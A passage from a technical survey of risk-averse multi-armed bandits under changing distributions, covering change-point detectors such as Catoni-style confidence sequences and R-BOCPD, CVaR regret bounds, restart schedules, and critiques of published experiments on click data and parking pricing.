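The mean is the most efficient quantity to monitor when the whole distribution shifts, but a detector based on it misses the change in spread. CVaR is the best choice for a change in spread. It misses the change in the upper half, but a learner that maximises CVaR does not need to react to that change. A test of the whole distribution would detect it and restart the learner unnecessarily.

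Testing the whole distribution also takes many pulls when a change is confined to the tail. If only the worst tenth of outcomes changes, the two distribution functions can't differ by more than 0.1 at any point. The test therefore needs at least 760 pulls per half, even if a crash becomes ten times as deep. It needs at least 76,000 per half if only the worst hundredth changes. CVaR reflects the depth of a crash directly, although heavy tails make its estimate noisy.

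Ghatak and colleagues analysed only shifts in the mean of normally distributed rewards. They found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed fewer samples than a test of means when missing 10% to 70% of changes was acceptable, but more when the limit was below 5%. They also assumed two arms that change at the same time. This lets their learner work without forced exploration, but it excludes the case where only the neglected arm improves. Their algorithm did better than several other forms of Thompson sampling in a simulation of computing servers and on stock prices from 2010 to 2016. Its objective was still the average success rate, so a change in risk could make it restart but wouldn't make it choose a safer arm.

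Outside bandits, Fan and colleagues developed tests for changes in expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, in financial time series. Earlier tests often monitored the tail index, which measures how quickly the probability of extreme values declines. If every loss doubles, the tail index stays the same but the CVaR doubles. Tests of value at risk ignore the size of losses beyond the quantile. The method of Fan and colleagues handles observations that depend on one another and doesn't need the number of changes in advance. However, it examines a complete series, whereas a bandit learner must decide after every reward and observes rewards only from the arms it plays. The method also requires slightly more than a finite variance, so it doesn't cover the Student-t noise in the RS-SCB experiments.

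### A detector without a window

Much of the trouble with RHD comes from having to fix a window and a threshold in advance. Genalti, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Piecewise-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, removed both for learners that maximise mean reward. Instead of truncating extreme rewards, they use Catoni's estimator, which reduces their influence. The estimate is the value $m$ that solves

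$$\sum_i \phi\big(\lambda_i (X_i - m)\big) = 0, \qquad \phi(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) \ln\left(1 + |x| + \frac{|x|^{1+\epsilon}}{1+\epsilon}\right),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are scaling factors. At $\epsilon = 1$, a reward 100 scaled units from the estimate has only about nine times the influence of a reward one unit away. In an ordinary average, it would have 100 times the influence.

The detector builds a confidence sequence from this estimator. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new reward, that all contain the true mean with a chosen probability. The detector starts a new sequence at every reward and keeps updating the old ones. While the mean stays the same, all the intervals should contain it, so when intervals from two sequences no longer overlap, the detector reports a change and the learner restarts. The newer sequences use only recent rewards, so nobody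 has to choose how many rewards count as recent.

Let $v$ be a limit on $\mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^{1+\epsilon}$, where $\mu$ is the arm's mean, and let $\delta$ be the size of the jump. If the arm has enough pulls before the change, the detection delay is at most of order

$$\frac{v^{1/\epsilon} \ln T}{\delta^{(1+\epsilon)/\epsilon}}$$

pulls, with probability at least $1 - 14/T$. The chance of a false alarm is at most $14/T$. With finite variance, the delay has the familiar form $v \ln T/\delta^2$.

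The full algorithm, Robust-CPD-UCB, combines the detector with forced exploration and a bandit algorithm for heavy-tailed rewards. That algorithm splits an arm's rewards into groups and uses the median of the group averages. The share of forced exploration can rise with each restart, as in GLR-klUCB, so the learner doesn't need to know the number of changes. It does need $v$ and $\epsilon$, which appear in the formula for the intervals. Genalti and colleagues also proved that for $M$ changes no policy can guarantee regret below the order of

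$$(KM)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)} (vT)^{1/(1+\epsilon)} .$$

Robust-CPD-UCB matches this rate up to logarithms when the changes are large enough and far enough apart.

In tests on normal and Laplace rewards with a jump of 1 after 400 observations, the detector generally reacted sooner than a similar detector designed for finite variance. It raised no false alarms in 20 trials, but 20 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a bandit problem with three arms, 1,500 rounds and six changes, Robust-CPD-UCB had lower regret than M-UCB and sliding-window UCB, with both normal and Pareto rewards.

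In another test, Genalti and colleagues fitted constant segments to daily cryptocurrency closing prices and simulated Pareto rewards around them. Robust-CPD-UCB again had the lowest regret, although they compared it only with sliding-window UCB and a heavy-tailed method for fixed environments. The rewards were rescaled prices rather than returns, so the best arm was the currency with the highest price, not the one that would have earned an investor the most.

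The guarantees don't cover these experiments. The theorem requires at least $68 \ln(T^{(1+\epsilon)/\epsilon})$ pulls of an arm before the detector starts. In a run of 1,500 rounds, that is about 1,000 pulls with finite variance and 1,500 at $\epsilon = 0.5$. But the stretches between changes averaged only about 214 rounds, shared among three arms, so the detector must have started much earlier than the theorem allows. Updating so many confidence sequences is also slow, and the proven upper bound on computing time grows like $T^4$.

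*Non-stationary Bandits with Heavy Tail*, a short paper by Pan and Liu, combines Catoni's estimator with a Bayesian change-point detector. Its objective is also the mean, and it assumes a known, finite variance. It gives a regret bound but no experiments.

Genalti and colleagues designed their detector for changes in the mean, but a learner might be able to adapt it to CVaR. For a fixed threshold $s$, the average shortfall $\mathbb{E}[(s-X)^+]$ is an ordinary mean, and an arm's CVaR can't change unless this average changes for at least one $s$. The learner could therefore run the detector on the shortfalls below several thresholds, but neither paper that uses Catoni's estimator tests this.

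## A Bayesian detector with a risk index

RHD, the detector of Bhatt and colleagues, needs a fixed-length window. Alami and colleagues avoid the fixed window by combining Risk-LCB with a detector that considers every possible start of the current regime, the period since the last change. The detector works only with outcomes of 0 or 1, such as whether a patient has a complication. Outcomes in this section are losses unless stated otherwise, so 1 is the bad outcome. A run has $K$ arms, $T$ rounds and $M$ changes.

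### Competing forecasters

The method goes back to *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007). It calculates a probability distribution for the time since the last change and updates it after every observation. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020), Alami, Maillard and Féraud developed a simplified version, R-BOCPD, whose errors are easier to analyse.

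R-BOCPD runs a separate forecaster for each possible start of the current regime. A forecaster ignores all outcomes before its own start. After $m$ outcomes, $k$ of which were ones, it predicts another 1 with probability

$$\frac{k+1}{m+2} .$$

This is Laplace's rule, which gives 1/2 when there are no data and approaches the observed share of ones as data accumulate. Multiplying the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the outcomes that then occurred yields a score for its predictions. For $m$ outcomes with $k$ ones, the score is

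$$P = \frac{k!\,(m-k)!}{(m+1)!} .$$

A forecaster that starts at observation $s$ has made no predictions for the earlier outcomes, so the detector gives it the oldest forecaster's score for those. It then multiplies the result by a penalty $\eta$ below 1. If $r$ is the first observation since the last restart and $t$ is the latest, the detector restarts when some $s$ satisfies

$$\eta \, P(x_r,\dots,x_{s-1}) \, P(x_s,\dots,x_t) > P(x_r,\dots,x_t) .$$

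The left side is the score for two regimes with a change at $s$, reduced by the penalty, and the right side is the score for a single regime.

In the original Bayesian detector, the starting weight of a new forecaster is a sum over every way of dividing the past into regimes, and the number of ways doubles with each observation. Alami, Maillard and Féraud replaced this sum with the score of the oldest forecaster alone, which made their proofs possible.

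### Seven outcomes by hand

Suppose an arm produces the losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and let $\eta = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes since the last restart. The oldest forecaster gives the five zeros probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to a score of 1/6. It then gives the first 1 a probability of 1/7 and the second a probability of 1/4.

The forecaster that starts at the sixth outcome assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3 to the two ones. It also receives the score of 1/6 for the five zeros.

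| Outcome | Loss | Score of the oldest forecaster | Penalised score of the forecaster starting at the sixth outcome | Restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1/6 | not yet started | no |
| 6 | 1 | 1/42 | 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/72 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 1/168 | 1/7 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/126 | yes |

At the seventh outcome, the newer forecaster overtakes the oldest. No other forecaster has a penalised score above 1/420. The detector restarts with the next outcome, so it also discards the two outcomes of 1 that led it to detect the change.

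Implementing the detector from the published update formulas requires care. The proofs apply the $1/n$ penalty only to the newer forecasters. If it also applies to the oldest forecaster, as the printed recursion allows, the penalties cancel and the detector restarts as soon as an outcome differs from the ones before it. The printed starting weight also multiplies different forecasters' predictions for the latest outcome, instead of one forecaster's predictions for all outcomes. For the outcomes 0, 0, 1, it gives 1/24 instead of the correct score of 1/12.

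### Choosing the penalty

Two ones after five zeros are weak evidence of a change, so a penalty of $1/n$ makes the detector very sensitive. It can restart as early as the sixth outcome. For fair coin flips, 6 of the 64 possible sequences of six outcomes trigger a restart: 000111, 000011, 001111 and the same three with zeros and ones swapped. The detector therefore has a 9% chance of a false alarm within six flips.

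Alami, Maillard and Féraud proved that the chance of a false alarm before the next change stays below $\delta$ if $\eta$ is small enough. Their analysis of the detection delay then uses $\eta = 1/n$, which is too large for the false-alarm condition at any $\delta$. With 50 outcomes on each side of a possible change and $\delta = 0.05$, the 2020 condition requires $\eta$ below about one in 11 million, while $1/n$ is one in 100. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) nevertheless states that a penalty of about $1/n$ satisfies the conditions on both false alarms and delay.

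A penalty that small makes little difference if the detector has a long history. After 100 zeros, the detector needs six ones in a row to restart, compared with two at $\eta = 1/n$. But after only five zeros, it needs more than 100 ones. A learner with this penalty would be slow to detect a second change that came soon after the first.

The penalty also affects how R-BOCPD compares with the likelihood ratio test in GLR-klUCB. Apart from a term that depends on where the split is, both detectors compare the same quantity with a threshold. In the earlier example, where an arm averages 0.5 over 100 pulls and 0.9 afterward, the likelihood ratio test needed about 60 new pulls with a false-alarm tolerance of 0.001. R-BOCPD needs about 20 at $\eta = 1/n$, but about 55 if $\eta$ is 1,000 times smaller. Most of the difference in speed therefore comes from the tolerance for false alarms.

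Alami, Maillard and Féraud report that R-BOCPD outperformed an improved likelihood ratio test and compared favourably with the original Bayesian detector. They simulated 2,500 sequences for each comparison, with jumps in the mean from 0.01 to 1 and different amounts of data before the change.

They also call the detection delay asymptotically optimal. For a jump of size $d$ in the mean, the delay is at most of order $\ln(1/\delta)/(2d^2)$ when the detector has a long history and $\delta$ is small. No detector with the same false-alarm rate can have a delay shorter than about $\ln(1/\delta)/\mathrm{KL}$, where KL is the average evidence for the change that one new outcome provides. The two bounds are similar when the means are near 1/2, but they can differ greatly for rare events. If the chance of a loss rises from 2% to 6%, the upper bound is about eight times the lower bound.

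### One detector for each arm

Alami and colleagues run a separate copy of R-BOCPD on every arm. They call the full algorithm R-BOCPD-Risk-LCB. In each round:

1. With probability $1-\beta$, the learner plays the arm with the lowest Risk-LCB index, which is the arm's estimated risk minus a confidence margin. Otherwise it plays an arm at random.
2. It adds the outcome to that arm's data.
3. It runs the detector on that arm's outcomes since the arm's last restart.
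4. If the detector reports a change, the learner discards the data on that arm only.

M-UCB and RS-SCB discard the data on all arms after any alarm. Restarting a single arm saves the learner from relearning the arms that haven't changed. Alami and colleagues consider changes to individual arms more realistic than changes that affect every arm at once.

They suggest setting $\beta$ to zero if all arms change together, since the learner can then detect a change from whichever arm it is playing. But the published algorithm would restart only that arm and keep out-of-date estimates for the rest, so it would need to be modified to restart every arm.

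Local restarts also work badly with Risk-LCB's very wide printed margin. If each of five arms has 4,000 pulls at round 20,000 and the tail share is 0.45, every arm has a margin of about 12. If the detector then restarts one arm, that arm's index falls far below the others, and the learner plays it almost exclusively until its margin narrows again. This takes about 3,400 rounds even if the arm is the worst of the five, so a single false alarm can lead to thousands of pulls of a bad arm.

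*Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Cheng and Maghsudi, 2023) describes a way to filter out false alarms when several learners face the same bandit. Each learner runs R-BOCPD on its own observations and those of its neighbours, and the learners decide by majority vote whether to restart. The objective is the mean reward.

### Delay, false alarms and relearning

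Alami and colleagues use regret in per-round CVaR and assume that every change moves an arm's mean by at least some fixed amount. Their proof then limits how often the learner plays arm $i$ when another arm is better. The expected number of such pulls is at most

$$\frac{\beta T}{K} + \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}[D_{i,k}] + \big(M + \mathbb{E}[F]\big)\, C .$$

The first term counts the arm's share of forced exploration. In the second, $D_{i,k}$ is the delay in detecting the $k$-th change. In the third, $F$ is the number of false alarms and $C$ is the limit on wrong pulls in one regime, taken from the bound for Risk-LCB in a fixed environment. A false alarm adds as much to the bound as a real change, because the learner must relearn the arm after either one.

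With $\beta = \sqrt{KM/T}$, the regret is of order

$$\frac{M L^2 \sigma^2 \ln T}{\Delta^2} + \sqrt{KMT} ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in risk between the best arm and any other. The constants $L$ and $\sigma$ are the ones in the Risk-LCB margin, with $L = 1/\alpha$ for CVaR. Apart from constants and logarithms, the second term is the same as for the mean-reward detectors.

This formula doesn't show the size of the jumps, which affects the delay. Suppose a run has 40,000 rounds, five arms and six changes, as in the synthetic experiment below. Then $\beta$ is 2.7%, and an ignored arm gets a forced pull about every 183 rounds. For a jump of 0.3 and $\delta = 0.05$, the asymptotic formula gives a delay of about 27 outcomes, or 4,900 rounds if the arm gets only forced pulls.

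| Part of the bound | Size in this example |
|---|---|
| Forced exploration | 1,100 rounds over all arms |
| Detection delay | 29,000 rounds, if all six changes affect ignored arms |
| Relearning, for a gap in CVaR of 0.5 | 55 million pulls of each poor arm |

The last figure is large because the Risk-LCB margin is wide. The first two show that $\sqrt{KM/T}$ is too small for this run. Raising $\beta$ to 14% would reduce their sum from about 30,000 rounds to 11,000.

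Setting $\beta$ this way also requires knowing $T$ and $M$. Alami and colleagues suggest that a learner without this knowledge could model changes as arriving in a Poisson process with a rate that decreases over time. Their regret bound covers only a fixed $\beta$.

### The two experiments

The synthetic experiment has five arms with outcomes of 0 or 1, 40,000 rounds and six changes, each of which may affect only some of the arms. The second experiment uses click data from Yahoo's front page and has four articles, 36,000 rounds and ten changes. Both use a tail share of 0.45 and average the results over 60 runs.

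Alami and colleagues compare their algorithm with three others based on Risk-LCB. Two, Discounted Risk-LCB and Sliding-window Risk-LCB, phase out old outcomes at a fixed rate. The third, GLR-Risk-LCB, detects changes with the likelihood ratio test.

Alami and colleagues plot cumulative regret but give no table of final values. They report that R-BOCPD-Risk-LCB did best in both experiments, and they describe the difference on the Yahoo data as huge.

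It's hard to tell what caused the difference. With the printed margin, the two forgetting methods would play the arms almost equally. In the synthetic experiment, for example, the formula for sliding-window UCB gives a window of about 530 rounds, and even an arm pulled in every one of those rounds would have a margin of 33. The experiments probably used a smaller margin, but the paper doesn't report it. It also doesn't report the value of $\eta$ or the false-alarm tolerance of the likelihood ratio test, so we can't tell whether the two detectors were equally cautious.

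The Yahoo data would also be difficult for any detector if the click rates are low. Suppose an article's click rate rises from 4% to 6%. Even at $\eta = 1/n$, R-BOCPD would need about 6,700 views of the article before the change and as many after it. Changes occur about every 3,300 rounds on average, and the learner has to divide those rounds among four articles. At the recommended $\beta$ of 3.3%, an article that the learner otherwise ignores would get only about 27 forced views in that time.

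### CVaR and the mean agree on binary losses

These experiments can't show whether an algorithm manages risk well. If an arm has a loss of 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, its mean loss is $\mu$. The worst share $\alpha$ of its outcomes contains all the ones, provided they fit, and zeros fill the rest. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{\alpha}\right) .$$

At $\alpha = 0.45$, arms with loss probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 have CVaRs of 0.44 and 0.67. For loss probabilities below 0.45, the CVaR is the mean loss divided by 0.45, so the CVaR and the mean rank these arms identically. All arms with a loss probability of 0.45 or more have a CVaR of 1 and tie for last place.

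The arm with the lowest mean loss thus always has the lowest CVaR, so a learner that ignored risk and minimised the mean would still aim for an arm that is optimal under both objectives. If every loss probability is below 0.45, the learner's CVaR regret is its ordinary regret multiplied by 2.2.

The experiments did not include a mean-reward learner for comparison, although Alami had already studied one with the same detector in *Bayesian Change-Point Detection for Bandit Feedback in Non-stationary Environments* (2023). That learner has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KMT}$, and Alami tested it on binary rewards and Yahoo clicks too. Comparing the two methods would have shown whether the risk index adds anything besides a wider margin.

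The Yahoo experiment has a further problem if clicks are treated as rewards, as they normally would be. An article's worst 45% of outcomes are then all zeros unless its click rate exceeds 55%, so any article below that rate has a CVaR of zero. If all four articles are below it, they tie and every algorithm has zero regret.

Alami and colleagues call the outcomes rewards, but their formula averages the largest 45% and their algorithm looks for the arm with the lowest result. They don't explain how they converted clicks into losses. The possible readings have very different consequences for two articles with click rates of 4% and 6%:

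| Reading of the click data | Value of the 4% article | Value of the 6% article | Learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click is a reward; maximise the average of the worst 45% | 0 | 0 | neither |
| A click is a loss; minimise the average of the worst 45% | 0.089 | 0.133 | the 4% article |
| A click is a reward; maximise the average of the best 45% | 0.089 | 0.133 | the 6% article |

The first reading is risk-averse, but under it the large differences in regret that the paper reports are possible only if some click rates exceed 55%. The second follows the printed formulas and makes the learner look for the least popular article. Under the third, the learner looks for the most popular article but evaluates articles only by their best outcomes, so it isn't risk-averse.

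Counting a missing click as a loss of 1 doesn't help, because it only shifts the values in the first reading by 1. Both articles would have a CVaR of 1.

Alami and colleagues also mention a second risk measure, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, but don't use it in their experiments. It can rank arms differently from the mean even when rewards are binary. If the multiple is 2, an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has a value of $0.1 - 2 \times 0.09 = -0.08$, which is lower than the value of 0 for an arm that never gives a reward.

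A small change to the synthetic experiment would have made CVaR relevant. Each arm could still have two possible outcomes, but with different stakes for each arm, as in the crash example. If arm B crashes in 5% of pulls, its mean of 2.35 is better than A's, but its CVaR at a tail share of 0.1 is −3.5, much worse than A's. R-BOCPD could monitor whether each pull of B was a crash without any modification.

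### Beyond zeros and ones

Alami and colleagues list the restriction to binary outcomes as the first limitation of their method, and warn that the detector may make errors if real outcomes follow another distribution. They add that a Bayesian detector's prior assumptions and settings can be hard to choose, and they leave a better exploration strategy to future work.

Monitoring the mean is enough for binary outcomes, but not when outcomes can take more values. Suppose an arm at first gives a reward of 0.5 every time, then switches to giving 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean is still 0.5, but the CVaR at a tail share of 0.45 falls from 0.5 to 0.

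Replacing each reward $x$ with 1 with probability $x$, and 0 otherwise, would make such rewards binary. But the detector would then receive fair coin flips both before and after the change, so it could not detect the change.

Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines extended R-BOCPD to any finite number of categories. With $O$ categories, each forecaster assigns category $o$ the probability $(k_o+1)/(m+O)$, where $k_o$ is the number of times $o$ has occurred in $m$ outcomes. The restart rule stays the same.

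This version can detect a change in spread. Suppose we sort rewards into low, middle and high, and observe ten middle rewards followed by one low and one high. The score for two regimes is then about 15 times the score for one. At $\eta = 1/n$ the penalty is 1/12, so the detector restarts.

Using categories has drawbacks. Someone must choose the boundaries in advance, and the detector doesn't react if a crash deepens but stays in the lowest category. With more categories, each forecaster has more probabilities to learn, so it needs more data to predict well.

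Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines used the extension in reinforcement learning, where the categories are the states that can follow an action. They report that a learner using this detector to maximise average reward performed almost as well as one that knew when the changes would occur. They expect the method and its guarantees to carry over to exponential families, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. They also note that the detector favours large changes over small ones.

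Markovich and Puchkin (2024), in *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts*, apply the idea of competing forecasters to real-valued vectors. Their experts estimate the score function, which describes how the logarithm of the probability density changes from point to point. Markovich and Puchkin report promising results on artificial and real data. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) presents a detector for changes in the mean of normally distributed vectors. Its delay is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, but it would also miss a change in spread alone.

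Rare losses raise another difficulty, even when outcomes are binary. Alami and colleagues argue that missing a small change in the mean is harmless because CVaR can change by at most $1/\alpha$ times as much. This factor is 2.2 at their tail share of 0.45, but 100 at a tail share of 0.01. In the second case, if an arm's chance of a loss rises from 0 to 1%, its CVaR rises from 0 to 1, the highest value possible. Even if the learner plays that arm in every round, it waits 100 rounds on average for the first loss.

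## Continuous decisions, periodic restarts and changing risk levels

A learner can also adapt to change without detecting it, by restarting on a fixed schedule, as Rexp3 does for mean rewards. The theory assumes a limit on the total drift, but individual changes can be too small to detect. For CVaR, researchers have developed this approach mainly for decisions on a continuous scale, such as a price. Outcomes in this section are losses, and a run has $T$ rounds.

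### Why a schedule can be enough

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, gave the basic argument for average costs. Suppose the learner restarts its algorithm every $H$ rounds. Let $G(H)$ be a limit on its regret within one block, measured against the best fixed decision for that block, and let $V$ be the variation budget. The total dynamic regret is then at most

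$$\left\lceil \frac{T}{H} \right\rceil G(H) + 2HV .$$

As in the Rexp3 calculation, the first term accounts for relearning and the second for drift within blocks. If costs move by at most $v$ in total during a block, the cost of the decision that was best at the start can rise by at most $v$, and the cost of any other decision can fall by at most $v$. The original decision is therefore at most $2v$ worse than the best one, which adds up to at most $2Hv$ over the block and $2HV$ over the run.

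### Setting a price from sampled losses

Siyi Wang, Zifan Wang and co-authors applied this argument to CVaR in *Risk-Averse Learning with Non-Stationary Distributions*. Their learner starts each round with a price $x$.

1. It picks a random direction $u$, which for a single price means up or down with equal probability, and charges $x + \delta u$ for a small $\delta$.
2. It observes $n$ losses at that price.
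3. It computes the CVaR of these $n$ losses, $\hat{C}$.
4. It changes $x$ to $x - \eta\,\frac{d}{\delta}\hat{C}u$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $d$ is the number of quantities it has to set. If the result is outside the allowed range, the learner moves it back inside.

Researchers call this a zeroth-order method because it uses only the losses, not their slopes. Step 4 still follows the slope on average. Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and the CVaR is 0.0100 at the higher price and 0.0104 at the lower one. The estimated slope is $0.0100/0.05 = 0.2$ if the learner tries the higher price and $-0.0104/0.05 = -0.208$ if it tries the lower one. The two estimates average −0.004, which is the correct slope, but each is about 50 times too large in magnitude.

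At a restart, the learner resets its step size and number of samples but keeps its latest price. For general convex costs, the theorem uses a constant step size, so a restart changes nothing if the number of samples is also constant.

### A budget for changing distributions

The variation budget $V_D$ limits the sum of the Wasserstein distances between successive distributions:

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2) + W_1(\mathcal{D}_2, \mathcal{D}_3) + \dots + W_1(\mathcal{D}_{T-1}, \mathcal{D}_T) \le V_D .$$

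Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the distribution of the noise in round $t$, such as the weather's effect on demand. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of noise, the CVaR changes by at most $L/\alpha$ times the distance, and the drift term in the regret becomes $2HLV_D/\alpha$. The paper's assumptions limit only how fast the loss changes with the price, but the proof also requires the same limit on how fast it changes with the noise.

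$V_D$ accounts for changes in spread, unlike a budget on means. For a single jump, it is also much smaller than an earlier measure, which summed each distribution's distance from the average distribution of the whole run. If one jump of size 0.1 occurs halfway through 6,000 rounds, the earlier measure is 300, while $V_D$ is 0.1.

The guarantee is useful only if $V_D$ grows more slowly than $T$. It is therefore not useful for the Benac and Godin simulation, where each round moves an arm's distribution by about 3% of its standard deviation on average, so the total movement grows at least in proportion to the length of the run.

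### How far extra samples help

The regret bounds depend on how the number of samples per round grows with block length. The rates below ignore logarithmic factors and assume the learner takes about $H^a$ samples in every round. A strongly convex cost function curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, as a parabola does.

| Sampling exponent a | Convex costs | Strongly convex costs |
|---|---|---|
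| up to 1 | $T^{4/(4+a)}\,V_D^{a/(4+a)}$ | the same |
| 1 to 4/3 | $T^{4/5}\,V_D^{1/5}$ | $T^{4/(4+a)}\,V_D^{a/(4+a)}$ |
| above 4/3 | $T^{4/5}\,V_D^{1/5}$ | $T^{3/4}\,V_D^{1/4}$ |

With $n$ samples per round, the bound simplifies to order $T/n^{1/4}$ until it reaches its limit, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. For a fixed drift budget, it reaches the limit at about $T^{4/5}$ samples per round for convex costs and $T$ for strongly convex ones. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 1,050 and 6,000 samples per round in a run of 6,000 rounds.

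Extra samples stop helping because they reduce the error in the estimated CVaR but not the noise from trying only one direction per round. In the example above, the two CVaR values were exact, yet the slope estimates were still 0.2 and −0.208.

For convex costs, the best CVaR rate equals the one Besbes and colleagues derived for average costs when the learner observes only noisy costs. For strongly convex costs, Besbes and colleagues achieved $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is lower than the CVaR rate, but they also assumed an upper limit on the curvature.

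The learner must know the drift budget to choose $H$. If the true budget is ten times the assumed one, the drift term is ten times as large. If the learner had chosen $H$ using the correct budget, the whole bound for convex costs would have risen by a factor of only $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6.

### The parking experiment

In the 2024 experiment, the learner sets the price of parking to keep about 70% of spaces occupied. Occupancy is $\xi_t - 0.15x_t$, where $\xi_t$ is random demand and $x_t$ is the price. The loss is the squared distance from the target occupancy plus a small penalty on high prices, and the tail share is 0.5. The learner runs for 6,000 rounds, restarts every 200, and takes 8, 16 or 24 samples per round.

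Demand is uniformly distributed over a range whose upper end rises during the first half of the run. At round 3,000 the range jumps from about 0.85–1.14 to about 1.07–1.10, then widens slowly. The learned price catches up with the best price, and more samples reduce the total loss.

The results don't show that restarts help, because the experiment has no comparison without them. The timing of the jump is also favourable, since it accounts for about 80% of the drift after the first block and comes one round before a restart. A jump in the middle of a block would have been a harder test.

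The experiment doesn't test risk aversion either. Because demand is symmetric around its average, both the mean and the CVaR of the loss are low when average occupancy is close to the target. Just before the jump, the best price is about 1.95 for CVaR and 1.93 for the mean.

### Two prices per round and a rare surge

Much of the noise in the slope estimate disappears if the learner tries both $x + \delta u$ and $x - \delta u$ in the same round and uses the difference between their CVaRs. In the earlier example, this gives −0.004 every time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback*, analysed the one-point and two-point versions for losses that arrive up to a fixed number of rounds late. When each version observed 16 losses per round, the two-point learner followed the best price faster and had lower regret. The proven rates don't explain this advantage,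 because they differ only when the learner takes more than about $T$ samples per round.

Wang and colleagues also ran a parking test that does separate risk from the mean. In 10% of cases, demand comes from a higher range, as it might during a special event. They trained the two-price learner with tail shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, where 1 means minimising the average loss.

Once prices had settled, the learner with a tail share of 1 let occupancy exceed the target by more than 0.1 about 10.5% of the time, which is roughly how often demand surges. The learner with a tail share of 0.1 did so 8.5% of the time and had the lowest tail loss, but also the highest average loss. For a short time after the target changed, its tail loss was higher than that of the other learners.

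The benefit might have been larger with more samples. The learner took eight at each price and used the largest of the eight losses as its estimate of the worst tenth. For uniformly distributed losses, the largest of eight on average equals the CVaR for a tail share of about 0.22 rather than 0.1.

### When the tail share itself changes

An investor may become more cautious in a downturn, and a robot may need more caution on rough ground. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, a December 2025 paper from the same group, lets the tail share $\alpha_t$ change from round to round. The learner knows its current value. The paper measures two kinds of variation:

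$$V_f = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \sup_x \mathbb{E}\,|J_t(x,\xi) - J_{t-1}(x,\xi)|, \qquad V_\alpha = \sum_{t=2}^{T} |\alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1}| ,$$

where $J_t(x,\xi)$ is the loss at price $x$ when the noise is $\xi$. The noise distribution stays fixed here, and the loss function moves instead.

The paper gives two algorithms. The zeroth-order one works as before. The first-order one also observes the slope of every sampled loss. It adds up the slopes of the losses in the tail and divides by $n\alpha_t$. Both algorithms keep a constant step size and never restart, and the division into blocks appears only in the proof. Besbes and colleagues had already shown that, for average losses and noisy slopes, a well-chosen constant step size achieves the same rate as restarting.

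The first-order algorithm has regret of order $T^{2/3}(V_f+V_\alpha)^{1/3}$ if it takes at least about $T^{2/3}$ samples per round. The zeroth-order algorithm has regret of order $T^{4/5}(V_f+V_\alpha)^{1/5}$ if it takes at least about $T^{4/5}$. In a run of 500 rounds, these sample counts are about 63 and 144 per round. The powers in the regret bounds are the same as for average costs. The paper calls its regret bound sharper than the restarting algorithm's. For a fixed drift budget, though, both zeroth-order bounds are of order $T/n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples per round, and both stop improving at the same $n$.

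The full bound also contains $V_\alpha$ divided by the square of the smallest tail share, which is too pessimistic. For losses between 0 and 1, the proof allows the CVaR to change by $|1/0.1 - 1/0.2| = 5$ when the tail share falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The true maximum is 0.5, because the CVaR at 0.2 is the average of the CVaR at 0.1 and the mean loss in the next-worst tenth. In general, dividing $V_\alpha$ by the smallest tail share is enough.

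The experiments again use parking prices, now over 500 rounds. In the main experiment, the target occupancy rises from 0.65 to 0.70 after round 200 and $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Both algorithms converge to the best price, but the first-order algorithm converges faster. In further tests, regret rises with the number of switches in the target or in the tail share. The first-order algorithm also beats the best fixed price and two learners that each ignore one kind of variation.

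It's unclear whether the learner becomes more or less cautious in the main experiment. The text describes the move to 0.8 as more conservative, which fits the paper's definition of CVaR as the average loss above the $\alpha$-quantile. But in the minimisation formula used in the proofs, $\alpha$ is the tail share, so 0.8 would mean less caution. The two readings agree only at 0.5. The change in target alone lowers the best price from about 2.21 to 1.89. The change in $\alpha_t$ then lowers it to 1.84 if the tail share is 0.8, or raises it to 1.96 if the tail share is 0.2.

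Either way, the tail share has little influence on the best price. Demand is again symmetric, and without the penalty on high prices the same price would be best at every tail share. The test with a single sample per round involves no risk aversion, because the CVaR of a single loss is the loss itself. The first-order learner therefore follows the slope of the average loss, and $\alpha_t$ affects only the size of its steps.

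### From prices to arms

The drift argument also works for a finite set of arms. If $V_D$ limits the total movement of the arms' distributions, an arm's CVaR can move by at most $V_D/\alpha$. A rough calculation then gives the cost of scheduled restarts. Take $\sqrt{KH/\alpha}$, the order of the best possible worst-case regret in a fixed environment, as the regret from learning in each block of $H$ rounds with $K$ arms. Balancing this against the drift gives a total of order

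$$K^{1/3}\,\alpha^{-2/3}\,V_D^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} .$$

For five arms, a million rounds, $V_D = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is about 136,000, compared with 29,000 for the mean. Neither figure includes constants.

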